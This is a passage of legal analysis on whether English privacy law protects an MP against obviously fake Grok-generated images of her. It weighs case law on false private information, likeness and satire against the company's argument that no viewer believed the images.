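The argument is persuasive for convincing deepfakes but less so for obvious ones, because the reasons for treating pictures as worse than words do not fully apply to them. A real photograph is intrusive partly because it reveals so much detail about its subject, but the intimate detail in a fake is invented. Audiences also tend to believe pictures, but SpaceXSI denies that they would believe the images it left up. Moosavian defines deepfakes as highly realistic, so she is mostly writing about convincing fakes.

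Asato only needs to show that an obviously fake picture is no better than an obviously fictional story, not that it is worse. If Quigley had illustrated his novella with faked pictures of the couple, it is hard to imagine Eady banning the text but allowing the illustrations. Most people would probably find the pictures more humiliating than the text, whether or not anyone thought they were real. Parliament has taken a similar approach in the criminal law, where the offence of sharing intimate images covers a picture that "shows or appears to show" someone in an intimate state.

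But this version depends almost entirely on *Quigley*. In the other cases on false text, the publisher wanted to be believed, so extending those cases to pictures would protect people only against fakes that are meant to deceive. If a court distinguished *Quigley* or declined to follow it, the remaining cases would not help Asato with the pictures that no sensible viewer believed.

The argument also works only for images that show something private, as Moosavian accepts. The assault video clearly does. A bikini picture is less clear because it does not show nudity, although Asato can say that users were sexualising her body without her consent. The picture of her pregnant in a kitchen concerns her physical condition, which is on the Supreme Court's list, but it is a caricature and hardly purports to report a pregnancy. Political opinions are also on the list, but an MP's politics are mostly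 public, and an extremist symbol attached to her looks more like an insult or a libel than an invasion of privacy. The judge may have to consider each picture separately.

There is almost no case law on doctored images. Moosavian found two claims in Northern Ireland, but in one the judge decided that the photograph was genuine, and in the other the newspaper had only cropped and enlarged a photograph. A closer case is *GYH v Persons Unknown* (2017), brought by a sex worker who faced a series of false allegations online, along with altered intimate images. Mr Justice Warby dealt with all the material together, so he did not say whether an altered picture is private in its own right or what difference it would make if viewers knew about the alteration.

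### Whether this is really defamation

The main objection to protecting false private information is that English law already has a tort for harmful falsehoods, defamation, whose limits Parliament and the courts have worked out over a long time. A claimant must show serious harm to her reputation, and a defendant who proves that what he published was true has a complete defence. Under *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891), a court will not grant an interim injunction against a defendant who says he will prove the truth of his words, unless that defence is bound to fail. Judges grant them much more readily in privacy cases. If claimants could relabel a libel claim as a privacy claim, they could avoid these limits and silence critics before trial.

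There is also a conceptual objection to treating false information as private. Gittes repeats the lawyer Paul Stanley's example of a heterosexual footballer who is falsely described as gay. It sounds strange to say that he has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a homosexuality that does not exist. SpaceXSI's position is close to this objection, and the example shows that the difficulty is real.

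In *Terry v Persons Unknown* (2010), the footballer John Terry sought an interim injunction to stop a story about his private life. Mr Justice Tugendhat thought Terry's real concern was his reputation and refused the injunction. He also sorted the cases where privacy and defamation might overlap into groups. He saw the main difficulty in allegations of voluntary conduct that was personal and discreditable but not seriously unlawful, where a claimant could deprive the defendant of the defence of truth by suing only in privacy.

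In *Defamation and False Privacy, some thoughts*, the barrister Hugh Tomlinson imagined a newspaper planning to report that a man has a brain tumour, and also syphilis that he caught from a prostitute. On Tugendhat's approach, the man could sue in privacy over the tumour whether or not he had one, but over the syphilis only if he had it. Tomlinson found it difficult to see why this distinction should matter, since Article 8 covers both privacy and reputation, and he favoured treating private information the same way whether it was true or false.

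In *McKennitt*, Buxton said that a privacy claim could be an abuse of process if the claimant's real complaint was that the allegations were false and the claimant had brought it to avoid the rules of defamation. Fordham repeated this in *Mullen*. The test is not easy to apply, because the subject of a false sexual story will usually object to both the lie and the intrusion. But it lets a judge stop a disguised libel claim without denying protection to all false private information.

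The objection does not fit Asato's case well. Her stated complaint is that she did not consent, and she is not asking the court to correct a lie. Both sides agree that the scenes never happened, so the company loses no defence of truth that it could have used. In *Quigley*, too, Eady noted that nobody suggested the couple were bringing a libel claim in disguise.

Defamation might not give her a remedy for the images SpaceXSI describes either. A libel claim depends on what ordinary readers would understand, and in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995) two actors lost over faked pornographic pictures because the accompanying article made the fakery clear. If the company's account of the remaining images is right, Asato might well lose in defamation because the images are obviously fake, which is also why the company says she should lose in privacy. The company could defend that result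 by arguing that the law should not protect people from fictions that nobody believes, but it would have to make that argument directly rather than rely on defamation to protect her where privacy does not.

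## Whether it matters that viewers know an image is fake

Most of the English cases on false private information involved publishers who wanted people to believe them. SpaceXSI argues that no sensible person believed the pictures of Asato were real. If the pictures deceived nobody, it is unclear what she has lost. That depends on which of her interests the tort protects, and judges have described those interests in more than one way.

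### The case that she has lost nothing

SpaceXSI starts from the claim that a picture reveals nothing about its subject if nobody believes it is real. On this view, a viewer who knows that Grok invented a picture of Asato already knew her face, and the rest of the image is a computer-generated guess.

A viewer who knows the image is fake could have imagined the scene himself. Tsachi Keren-Paz (2025) accepts in *Pornographic Deep Fakes* that nobody can reasonably expect to stay out of other people's fantasies, although he argues for wide liability over sexual fakes. SpaceXSI can argue that a picture everybody knows is invented is only a fantasy in visible form. Showing it to others may be cruel, but then the complaint is about an insult, and English law gives no general remedy for insults. Parliament has also created several criminal offences in this area since 2023, so a judge might think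 Parliament should fill any remaining gap.

The company would have some academic support. Keren-Paz, who teaches private law at the University of Sheffield, reports that John Hartshorne and Nicole Moreham regard true facts as the core of privacy. He also quotes Emily Laidlaw, who writes in a Canadian law journal that the North American tort of publicly disclosing private facts probably does not cover deepfakes, because the original picture may not have been private.

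### Charleston v News Group Newspapers

The House of Lords considered similar pictures in a libel case in 1995. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played a married couple, Madge and Harold Bishop, in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The makers of a pornographic computer game had put the actors' faces on the bodies of models in sexual poses. The News of the World printed the results under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?", according to the case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*. The article underneath explained that the actors had not consented and condemned the game's makers.

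The actors conceded that nobody who read the whole article would think less of them, but they sued over their reputations among people who had looked only at the headline and pictures. Tan (1995) reported in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* that the law lords unanimously rejected this claim. Lord Bridge said that a publication has a single meaning in libel, the one an ordinary, reasonable, fair-minded reader would take from all of it. The court has to take "the bane and the antidote" together, and people who read only headlines could hardly be described as reasonable readers.

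SpaceXSI's phrase "reasonable and sensible persons viewing that content" is close to Lord Bridge's test, which its lawyers may have had in mind. Under that test, a visible request to Grok would make clear that the picture was fake, as the article did in *Charleston*. A court would disregard users who scrolled past the request and believed the picture, however many there were.

But the test makes more sense in libel than in privacy. Reputation is what other people think of someone, so a libel court has to work out what they understood. A person can lose privacy even if nobody's opinion of her changes. Naomi Campbell's complaint about the photographs of her in the street did not depend on readers thinking worse of her.

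*Charleston* is also a narrower decision than its facts suggest. Because of the actors' concession, the law lords never had to decide whether the explanation was good enough. Keren-Paz points out that nobody asked them to consider whether printing the pictures was a new kind of wrong, and that they decided the case before the Human Rights Act brought Article 8 into English law. He adds that the newspaper, "albeit somewhat hypocritically", was taking the actors' side, and called them victims in a subheading. The users who asked Grok for pictures of Asato were not exposing anyone else's misconduct.

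Lord Nicholls agreed with the result in *Charleston* but warned that newspapers which print defamatory headlines "are playing with fire", because ordinary readers may miss a correction further down the page. 5RB's *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd* concludes that a libel claim over an altered image will probably fail if the article, headline or caption makes the alteration clear. The decision does not protect someone who reposts the picture without that explanation.

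The case is therefore good authority that a faked sexual picture can leave its subject's reputation intact. The court was not asked to decide whether she had lost something else.

### Audibert's two questions

When Lucie Audibert described the issue to Computer Weekly, she combined the question of whether a deepfake is an image of the victim with the question of whether the victim has an expectation of privacy in it. A court might decide that a picture Grok invented is not an image of Asato, which would leave her nothing to expect privacy in. Or it might accept that the picture is of her but hold that she cannot expect privacy in it because it reveals nothing.

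Audibert's own answer relies on how closely the image resembles the victim, which concerns her likeness, and on its purpose of degrading her, which concerns her dignity. Neither has much to do with information in the ordinary sense of something viewers learn. Asato's case is easier if the tort protects likeness or dignity in their own right than if it protects them only against the disclosure of facts.

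### Disclosure of facts

On the narrowest view, the tort covers only telling people private facts about someone, or things they will take for facts. *McKennitt* fits this view, because readers of Niema Ash's book would have supposed that her untrue allegations were true. A picture that nobody believes conveys neither a fact nor anything taken for one, so on this view viewers' disbelief would probably defeat the claim.

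However, a viewer may know that a scene never happened and still treat the body in it as a fair guess at the real one. An edit made from an ordinary photograph can keep the subject's build and posture, so viewers may think they know roughly what she looks like undressed. That impression may be quite wrong, but under *McKennitt* its accuracy does not matter. This argument is weak for a swimwear picture and does not work for an extremist symbol, but it shows that "viewers know the image is fake" can mean several things.

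### Control over one's likeness

English judges must take account of decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which has gone further than they have in protecting a person's image. The court's case-law factsheet, *Right to the protection of one's image* (2023), quotes a 2012 ruling that a person's image is "one of the chief attributes" of their personality. According to that ruling, protecting it depends mainly on the person's right to control how others use it, including a right to refuse publication.

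The court had applied this idea in *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009). A photographer entered the sterile unit of a private clinic and took two pictures of a one-day-old boy without his parents' permission, hoping to sell them the pictures. The clinic refused to hand over the negatives. The Greek courts dismissed a claim for damages, holding that a newborn was too undeveloped to perceive any infringement of his rights.

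The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8, although nobody had published the pictures. It said the key issue was that the photographer had kept identifiable pictures of the boy without consent, and that somebody could later use them against his or his parents' wishes, rather than whether the pictures were harmless.

If keeping a harmless photograph can breach Article 8, it is hard to see why altering a photograph to undress its subject, and publishing the result, should be allowed just because viewers can tell it is fake. On this view, the interference is the use of Asato's image, so what viewers believe matters much less. This also resolves Audibert's question about whether the picture is of Asato, because an edit that starts from a photograph of her literally uses her image.

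Keren-Paz finds a related idea in the work of Jeevan Hariharan, who holds that physical privacy includes an interest in not being watched or listened to without consent. On that theory, a nudification app interferes with the subject's physical privacy, at least where it needs a real image of her to make the fake one. Keren-Paz notes as a drawback that the theory starts to resemble a right of publicity, covering any use of a person's picture and not only intimate ones.

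*Reklos* also has limits as a precedent. The photographs were real, and the photographer took them in a room only medical staff were supposed to enter. The court also stressed that the baby had not "knowingly or accidentally" exposed himself to being photographed, whereas an MP often publishes pictures of herself. It expressly declined to decide whether protection depends on the subject knowing about the interference.

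English courts have not settled how far to follow it. *Weller v Associated Newspapers* concerned seven photographs on Mail Online that showed the faces of the singer Paul Weller's three children. *Case Law, Weller v Associated Newspapers* (Groppo, 2015) reports that the judge awarded the children £10,000 in total and that the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. According to Press Gazette's *Court of Appeal rules that Mail Online was wrong to publish pictures* (2015), the publisher had complained that the judge had in effect created an "image right" for the first time. That argument failed, but the law firm Brett Wilson concluded that *Weller* created no specific image right, even for children, and that the decision depended on the particular protection children receive and on the fact that this was a family outing.

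*Stoute v News Group Newspapers* (2023) supports the opposite conclusion. The Sun had published photographs of a couple on a public beach in Barbados after their company supplied protective equipment during the pandemic. The Court of Appeal upheld a judge's refusal to grant the couple an interim injunction against further publication. They would have had a much stronger case if English law gave people a general right to control their likeness. However, the decision concerned only an interim order, and the photographs were genuine pictures of adults doing something unremarkable in public.

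Moosavian therefore describes the position as ambiguous, and says that the courts must first decide whether to adopt *Reklos* in full or keep to their more sceptical approach. A judge could reasonably hesitate to adopt it in full. If every unauthorised use of a recognisable face raised an expectation of privacy, so would every caricature, and judges would have to separate the acceptable ones from the rest at the balancing stage. Asato can avoid asking the court to go that far by relying on what was done with her likeness as well as on the fact that someone used it.

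### Dignity and sexual autonomy

Someone who makes and shares a sexual picture of a woman against her will has used her for a sexual purpose. It may make no difference to her that everyone knows the picture is fake. Some viewers may even enjoy it more because they know she objected.

Judges often name dignity and autonomy as the values behind the privacy tort, and Moosavian traces this through a long line of cases. In *Campbell*, Lord Hoffmann said that the modern action protects people's right to control the spread of information about their private lives and their right to "the esteem and respect of other people". A fake sexual image can make people respect a woman less even if it reveals no information about her.

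This helps Asato, though perhaps less than it first seems. The values that explain a tort do not set its limits, and Lord Hoffmann was discussing a newspaper that had revealed true information. A court that protected dignity directly, without asking what information the defendant had misused, would nearly create the general remedy for insults that English law lacks. A rule based on sexual autonomy would be narrower. It would cover pictures that undress someone or put her in a sexual scene, but not a picture that shows her with an extremist symbol, however degrading she found it.

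The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law of England and Wales, accepted in its 2022 report on intimate images that making a sexual deepfake without consent is a "violation of the subject's sexual autonomy", according to Allen (2022) in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*. But it advised against making this a crime, because it thought the serious harm came when someone shared the image, and that a subject who did not know about the image suffered little or no harm. Allen criticises that conclusion, but the commission's reasoning is relevant here because it linked the harm to sharing and to the subject's knowledge, not to whether anyone believed the picture.

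### Keren-Paz on known fakes

Keren-Paz deals directly with the situation that SpaceXSI describes. His article makes four claims:

- Anyone who distributes a sexual fake of an identifiable person should be liable to her for breach of privacy if it appears real. So should people who host, view or make such images, except where they make them only for their own use.
- Nobody should be liable for sexual images of fictional characters, unless people would reasonably take them to show a real person. The publisher should then be liable to that person even if he had never heard of her.
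- There is a strong case for liability even when a sexual fake is obviously fake or comes with a disclaimer.
- Making a sexual fake for one's own use should not be a tort. But the maker should be liable if it gets out, even by accident, and perhaps also if the subject learns that it exists.

He calls images that a reasonable viewer would know to be fake "known fakes". They include drawings, poor edits, and excellent edits accompanied by text that explains what they are. A realistic Grok picture under a visible request would fit this definition. The exception for private use would not help SpaceXSI here, because Grok posts its results publicly.

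For fakes that look real, Keren-Paz compares information to genetics. A gene can come in several versions, called alleles. If the gene is private, he argues, so is every allele, including those a person does not have. Likewise, if the appearance of someone's naked body is private, so is every depiction of it, accurate or not. He also objects on practical grounds that a rule protecting only true information would force claimants to argue in court about the thing they wanted nobody to discuss. His example is a gay teenager from a strict religious family who would have to litigate whether a report of his sexuality was true.

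The genetic comparison explains why accuracy should not matter, but it is a weaker argument about images that nobody believes. An allele is a possible answer to a question about someone's body. A publisher who presents a false answer as true is at least discussing the private subject as if he knew about it, while one who says "I made this up" has not offered an answer. Keren-Paz sees this difficulty. He thinks known fakes do breach privacy, but adds "I am not certain" and calls this part of his argument provisional.

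Keren-Paz's main example of a known fake is a January 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, partly undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. He regards the armband as a "fair (if vile)" attack, since people could honestly believe that her politics were fascist, and it had nothing to do with her sex. He thinks the sexual part was different because it was irrelevant to her opinions and used her sex to humiliate her. He says that such images discourage women from taking part in public life.

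Keren-Paz chose Shaked as a hard case because the leaflet was political speech and was not very explicit. It also does not seem to have harmed her career, since she became a minister a few months later. Her case is still close to Asato's. By Asato's account, some Grok users made images of her with extremist symbols and others made sexualised ones. On Keren-Paz's reasoning, the symbols would probably be acceptable and the assault video would not. A bikini picture would be about as hard a case as the leaflet.

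The evidence he offers for the harm of known fakes varies in strength:

- In an American survey, Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace found that people regarded even labelled deepfakes as harmful, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. This is the most relevant evidence, but it records what the public thinks of such images and does not measure what happens to the people in them.
- The psychologist Daniel Wegner found in 1984 that telling people that "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged her reputation about as much as telling them that she did. This suggests that an association can stick after people have rejected the claim. Wegner's experiment used sentences, though, and a denial may leave readers wondering why anyone had raised the subject, which a request to Grok does not.
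- Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker found in 2025 that people judged a person more harshly after satire than after direct criticism, and used more dehumanising language in comments on satirical videos.
- Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, went to hospital with palpitations and anxiety after a sexual fake of her spread online, and says that she has censored herself since. She could tell that the body was not hers. But the subject of a fake always knows that, and her knowledge says little about what the viewers believed.

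Keren-Paz argues that a publication can be defamatory, harassing and discriminatory and still breach privacy. The remedy therefore need not lie in defamation alone, even though Wegner's findings and the satire research also concern reputation. A real intimate photograph published without consent is often all three, and nobody disputes that it breaches privacy. He adds that a sexual fake can humiliate its subject only because sex and nudity are private. The American lawyer Melville Nimmer wrote in 1968, of a woman's face on someone else's naked body, that "the resulting humiliation would have nothing to do with truth or falsity."

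This is the best answer to the company's argument, because it explains what the picture has to do with privacy even if the picture reveals nothing. Its weakness is that many insults also work by referring to private matters, and English courts have not treated a crude joke about a politician's sex life as a misuse of private information merely because sex is private.

Keren-Paz also considers the objection that a known fake is a kind of opinion rather than a statement of fact, expressing a fantasy about its subject or contempt for her. He answers with an analogy from defamation, where an opinion can be unlawful if it rests on false and defamatory facts. He argues that an opinion that rests on private facts, such as the claimant's naked body, should therefore be unlawful too, and that private facts include false ones. His argument seems to assume what he needs to prove. In defamation, the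 speaker presents the underlying facts as true, but the maker of a known fake does not claim that the scene took place.

He is more convincing when he says that any justification for a harsh parody should be considered at the balancing stage. A court can hold that a known fake engages privacy and still allow it because of what it contributes to public debate. Under SpaceXSI's argument, the court would never reach that stage, and would treat a pointed political cartoon and a gratuitous sexual image alike if both were obviously invented.

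### The criminal offences

Parliament chose which fake images to punish based on how they look. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since January 2024, makes it an offence to share "a photograph or film which shows, or appears to show, another person" in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consented. Section 66A's definition of a photograph covers computer-made and altered images, so long as the result "appears to be a photograph or film".

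Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added sections 66E to 66H, which took effect on 6 February 2026. Section 66E makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. Such an image must meet three conditions:

- it looks like a photograph or film of the person, or looks as if it includes one, although it is not genuine or not wholly genuine;
- it appears to be of an adult;
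- it appears to show the person in an intimate state.

Section 66F makes it an offence to request such an image. The request need not be addressed to anyone in particular, and the offence is complete even if no image results. Section 66G supplies definitions. For example, an image appears to be of an adult if that is the predominant impression it conveys.

All these offences therefore require something that looks like a photograph or film. They do not cover a pencil drawing or a crude cartoon, however explicit. Parliament kept the same wording in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, both in section 99, which creates an offence of supplying tools to make these images, and in Schedule 13, which amends the sharing offence.

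None of the sections requires anyone to believe that the image is real. The creation offence would make little sense if it did, because the only person who has seen a newly made image may be the man who made it, and he knows it is fake. Someone who asks for an image knows this too. There is no defence for labelling the image as fake, although the offences of creating, requesting and simple sharing allow a defence of reasonable excuse. A defendant might argue that a large "AI" mark across a picture stops it from appearing to be a photograph, but a caption above or below it does not change how the picture looks.

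The Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* recommended a similar rule for sharing, under which it should not matter whether an image was original, altered or created. Parliament rejected the commission's advice on making images and went further.

The offences do not decide Asato's claim, because a crime is not automatically a tort and the creation and request offences came too late to cover the images made in January. They do weaken the idea that an image cannot harm its subject if viewers know it is fake, because Parliament evidently thought such images could cause harm.

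The definition of an intimate state in section 66D gives SpaceXSI some help. It covers sexual acts, other things that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are exposed or covered only by underwear. But it excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". The Law Commission had proposed an exception for things ordinarily seen on a public street. Parliament's wording is wider and probably includes a beach, so an ordinary bikini picture may not be intimate in the criminal sense. The kitchen caricature and the extremist symbols are plainly not intimate. The assault video is less clear, because it contained no nudity and the court would have to decide whether what it showed was sexual.

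If the pictures that SpaceXSI left online are swimwear edits and caricatures, it can argue that Parliament did not make such pictures criminal, even though it was determined to act against deepfakes. Asato can answer that civil law often covers conduct not serious enough for prosecution.

### One picture in three settings

The *Murray* circumstances show where viewers' knowledge enters the test and how much it can change. Suppose someone wants a picture of a woman MP in her underwear. He might draw a crude cartoon and post it. Or he might reply to her own photograph with a request to Grok, which posts a photorealistic edit underneath. A stranger might then save that edit and post it elsewhere, without the request or any sign of where it came from.

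Several of the circumstances are the same whether or not viewers know the image is fake. Asato is a public figure, but her underwear has no connection with her public work. She has not consented, and anyone could work that out. Asking what she was doing and where is of little use, since she was not doing anything. A court could instead look at what the picture shows, an option *Mullen* left open.

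The cartoon and the Grok edit differ in the nature and purpose of the intrusion. The cartoonist has used only his imagination and her public face, and readers may see mockery as his aim. The Grok edit takes a photograph that she chose to publish and makes it look as if a camera had caught her undressed. The user's visible request helps the company because it shows viewers that the picture is fake, but it also hurts the company because it records, in his own words, that he wanted to undress her. When the stranger reposts the edit, viewers no longer see the request, so they lose both the warning and the evidence of the user's purpose.

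Each version probably affects her more than the last. The cartoon may hurt and embarrass her. The edit posted under the request does that too, and also gives strangers a lifelike sexual picture of her to look at, comment on and copy. After the repost, some people think it is real, and she has to explain to constituents or relatives that it is not.

How the publisher got the material matters less. The cartoonist took nothing from Asato. Grok used a photograph that was already public, which helps the company's case, though she had published it for another purpose. The stranger copied an image and may not have known it was fake.

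On these facts, a claim over the cartoon would probably fail at the first stage, though Asato could rely on *Quigley* to argue otherwise. A claim over the repost should pass that stage comfortably under the cases on false information. The edit posted under the visible request is the difficult case. Viewers' knowledge that it is fake reduces the harm caused by people believing the image is real, but it doesn't change the lack of consent, the purpose or the sexual subject matter. A court that applied *Murray* in the usual broad way would be more likely than not to find a reasonable expectation of privacy, but it could decide otherwise if it thought the tort was only about disclosure.

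| Version | If the wrong is disclosure | If it is loss of control over likeness | If it is harm to sexual autonomy | Looks like a photograph, as the offences require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude cartoon | Weak claim | Weak to arguable | Arguable | No |
| Grok edit under a visible request | Weak claim | Strong if courts follow *Reklos* | Strong | Yes |
| Same edit, reposted without the request | Strong claim | Strong if courts follow *Reklos* | Strong | Yes |

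The content of the picture matters as much as its setting. If the user had asked Grok to put an extremist badge on the MP's jacket, she would have no claim based on sexual autonomy in any of the three versions, and there would be no offence under section 66B or 66E. A reposted edit might still mislead people about her politics, but libel would be the natural claim. If the edit appeared under the visible request, she could rely only on control over her likeness, the account that English courts have been most reluctant to accept.

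## Satire, free expression and public figures

Even if Asato showed that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in an image, she could still lose, because the judge must then weigh her Article 8 right to privacy against the Article 10 right to freedom of expression. SpaceXSI's argument that viewers would not believe the image was real could help it at this stage, because satire is often obviously fictitious. But the company would also need to explain what message the image conveyed.

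### How the court weighs the two rights

English judges start from *Re S* (2004), which concerned whether newspapers could name a mother accused of murdering her son, when naming her would affect the boy's brother. Lord Steyn's principles there require a comparison of the two rights on the facts, but he did not supply a list of what makes a publication valuable. For that, courts borrow from *Axel Springer v Germany* (2012), a European Court of Human Rights case about a newspaper's reports of a television actor's arrest. Moosavian sets out its factors:

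- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and what the publication is about;
- how the person has behaved in the past;
- how the publisher got the information, and whether it is true;
- the content, form and consequences of the publication;
- how severe the sanction is.

Truth is on this list as something to weigh, which is a more modest role than SpaceXSI gives it.

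Moosavian also cites Nicole Moreham's point that English judges have traditionally asked whether a publication serves a recognised public interest, such as exposing hypocrisy or serious misconduct, or showing that someone is unfit for office. An invented picture can't expose anything Asato has done, so SpaceXSI would have to defend the pictures as comment.

### General interest, public role and form

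The court has to decide whether a particular picture of Asato added anything to the debate over banning nudification apps, which is a matter of general interest. In *Campbell*, Lady Hale put political speech at the top of a rough hierarchy, with educational and artistic expression next. Courts have given less protection to sexual images published without consent. The judge in *Mosley* regarded the footage as titillation, and the judge in *AMP* had "no doubt" that the claimant's privacy outweighed other people's wish to see and share her photographs. Neither case involved anything resembling satire, so they don't settle how a court should treat an image that its publisher says was a joke about politics.

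Politicians must tolerate more criticism than other people. Moosavian argues on Inforrm that a claimant's public status makes no difference to her strong rights over intimate images. That is a fair reading of the English cases on real images but too strong for caricature, where the European Court has counted a politician's status against him even when the picture was sexual. The *Axel Springer* factor also covers the subject of the publication. Asato's job makes her views on AI a proper subject for ridicule, but it is much harder to justify ridiculing her body on that basis.

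Form counts against a photorealistic edit at this stage too, because people can pass it off as real more easily than a drawing.

### Moosavian's three extra questions

The *Axel Springer* factors refer to "reports" and "obtaining" information, and Moosavian thinks they suit newspapers better than people who manufacture images. She proposes that courts also ask whether the maker of a deepfake was satirising or parodying someone, whether the deepfake expresses hatred or prejudice, and whether viewers can easily tell it is fiction.

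She points out that British copyright law already has an exception for parody, and she does not think sexual content automatically rules out satire. In a footnote, she suggests that Article 10 could arguably protect even the lewd deepfakes of Donald Trump in the cartoon *South Park*.

Her second question draws on *M'Bala M'Bala v France* (2015), in which the European Court refused to protect a comedian's antisemitic sketch, which it regarded as a rally "under cover of a comedy show". Moosavian says that sexual deepfakes made without consent are arguably also unprotected expression, because they harm women as a group. However, a bikini edit is quite different from an antisemitic rally, and the European Court has since protected cartoons that it accepted were sexist.

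The question about fiction bears directly on SpaceXSI's argument. Moosavian would give more weight to a deepfake that audiences recognise as invented, and less to one that misleads them or leaves them unsure. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, relaxing its disclosure rules for deepfakes that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Moosavian sees no conflict between her approach and the rule that privacy law covers false information, because obvious fiction would be only one factor among many.

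Moving the argument to the balancing stage makes a large practical difference. In the earlier example, someone posts a convincing fake nude of a private individual with a caption explaining that AI made it. On the strict version of SpaceXSI's argument, the caption ends her claim. At the balancing stage, the caption shows that the publisher wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but it doesn't give him a reason for publishing the picture, so she would almost certainly win. A cartoonist who drew a minister naked to mock an empty policy would have a reason, and would probably win too.

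Balancing two rights at the second stage usually takes evidence and often a trial, and a satirist without much money may delete a picture rather than pay to defend it. This seems the best argument for some kind of filter at the first stage. But the *Murray* test already filters out pictures with no private subject matter, and a judge can dismiss a claim early if it is hopeless at either stage. Satirists don't need a rule that also removes every claim over an obvious fake.

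### The painting in Vienna

The European Court of Human Rights considered obviously invented sexual images of a politician in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). An artists' association had exhibited a large painting by Otto Mühl, *Apocalypse*, at its Vienna gallery in 1998. It showed 34 people, including Mother Teresa, a cardinal and several politicians of the right-wing Freedom Party, in sexual positions. Mühl had painted the bodies and attached enlarged newspaper photographs of the faces, some with black bars over the eyes. One of the politicians, a member of parliament named Meischberger, sued after a visitor threw red paint over the part of the picture that showed him. He sued under an Austrian law that protects people's "legitimate interests" in images of themselves.

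The first court dismissed his claim because it gave more weight to the association's artistic freedom. It found that the painting revealed nothing about his private life, because it resembled a comic strip and obviously did not represent reality, but that such a picture could still degrade him "regardless of its relation to reality". The Vienna Court of Appeal reversed the decision, banned the association from exhibiting the painting and awarded him about €1,450. It held that artistic freedom did not cover distorting someone's image with wholly imaginary elements when the picture was not evidently satire.

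The European Court held by four votes to three that the ban breached Article 10. All the Austrian courts had agreed that the painting did not even suggest reality, and the majority regarded it as a satirical caricature. It thought the painting could "hardly be understood to address details of Mr Meischberger's private life" and concerned his public standing. As a politician, he had to tolerate more. His party had attacked Mühl's work, so the scene could reasonably be seen as a counter-attack. The majority also relied on facts particular to the case: he was one of the less famous people in the picture, red paint already covered his body, and the ban had no limit in time or place.

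Judge Loucaides, dissenting, found no satire in the painting. He thought the effect on the observer mattered, not what the painter meant to convey, and that calling something art did not excuse an insult. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that the painting was satirical but thought it violated Meischberger's dignity. They cited a 1987 decision in which Germany's constitutional court refused to protect cartoons of a politician as a copulating pig, although it accepted that they were art. They also quoted the free-speech scholar Eric Barendt, who had considered a magazine that parodies a celebrity and "uses a computerized image to portray her naked". Barendt thought the law should treat that as an assault on her dignity, whatever the magazine intended.

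This judgment gives SpaceXSI considerable support. Meischberger was an MP, the picture of him was far more explicit than a bikini edit, and the majority thought it was hardly about his private life because nobody could take it literally. The company could cite that reasoning even at the first stage. The majority's concern about an unlimited ban could also help the company resist the compliance order. An order that stopped Grok from making any image of Asato would block harmless caricatures as well as abusive images, so an order that only stopped Grok from undressing her would be easier to justify.

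Asato can reply that the majority weighed her kind of interest against free expression, which is what SpaceXSI wants the English court to avoid. The majority accepted that the ban pursued the legitimate aim of protecting Meischberger's rights, although everyone agreed that the scene was imaginary. It also stressed that Mühl had painted the bodies "in an unrealistic and exaggerated manner", whereas a Grok edit usually tries to make the body look real. The painting was also one artist's work for an exhibition, with dozens of targets and a recognisable history.

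The judgment does not settle the English first-stage question for either side. Austrian law protected a person's legitimate interests in their image, so Meischberger did not need to show that the painting misused private information. Dissenting judges Spielmann and Jebens also thought that using Meischberger's photograph without consent was itself a problem under Article 8. Two years later, the court supported their view of image rights when it made control over one's image central to its reasoning in *Reklos*.

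### The cartoons in Elvas

The European Court of Human Rights considered satire of a woman in a later case, *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022). The applicant, a local politician, had posted three cartoons by a local artist on his blog in 2008. They showed the mayor of Elvas as a donkey in a suit, beside a bare-breasted sow in lace stockings and high heels. The Portuguese courts found that the sow represented a councillor, E.G., who was the mayor's right-hand woman. They convicted the applicant of aggravated defamation and fined him €1,800. The trial judge accepted that he had mainly wanted to criticise the council, but thought that insinuations about a woman's sexual behaviour went clearly beyond political satire.

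The European Court unanimously found a breach of Article 10. According to Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights*, the court held that the Portuguese courts had taken the cartoons out of their political context. The drawings belonged to a series about the council, the pigs around the sow were also undressed, and the blogger's comments did not mention E.G.'s political work or her sex life. The court accepted that the cartoons echoed "regrettable stereotypes" about women in power, but thought they stayed within satire's normal exaggeration. It also objected to the criminal penalties and noted that the blogger had removed the cartoons as soon as he learned of her complaint.

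Three of the judges agreed with the result but wrote separately about the sexism. Judge Motoc described the case as an example of symbolic violence against women in politics. Balzaretti (2022), in *Political Satire and Sexist Stereotypes*, regrets that the majority said so little on the subject. She also warns against a general ban on sexist expression, because people disagree about what is sexist and officials can use such bans against feminists. She cites a French official's threat to ban the book *I Hate Men*. Her preference for deciding case by case fits Moosavian's second question only if judges weigh discrimination against other factors rather than treat it as an automatic disqualification.

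The Elvas judgment probably protects the picture of Asato pregnant in a kitchen, if it was a caricature about her politics. It is less helpful to SpaceXSI on the sexualised edits, because a user who asks Grok to put an MP in a bikini makes her body the whole subject of the picture. The court protected the cartoon of a sow partly because it did not think the cartoonist was commenting on E.G.'s sex life. He had drawn an animal to mock a council.

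### Political mockery or an attempt to silence her

The timing of the requests matters to both sides. Asato condemned AI undressing on 6 January, and users began making pictures of her about five days later.

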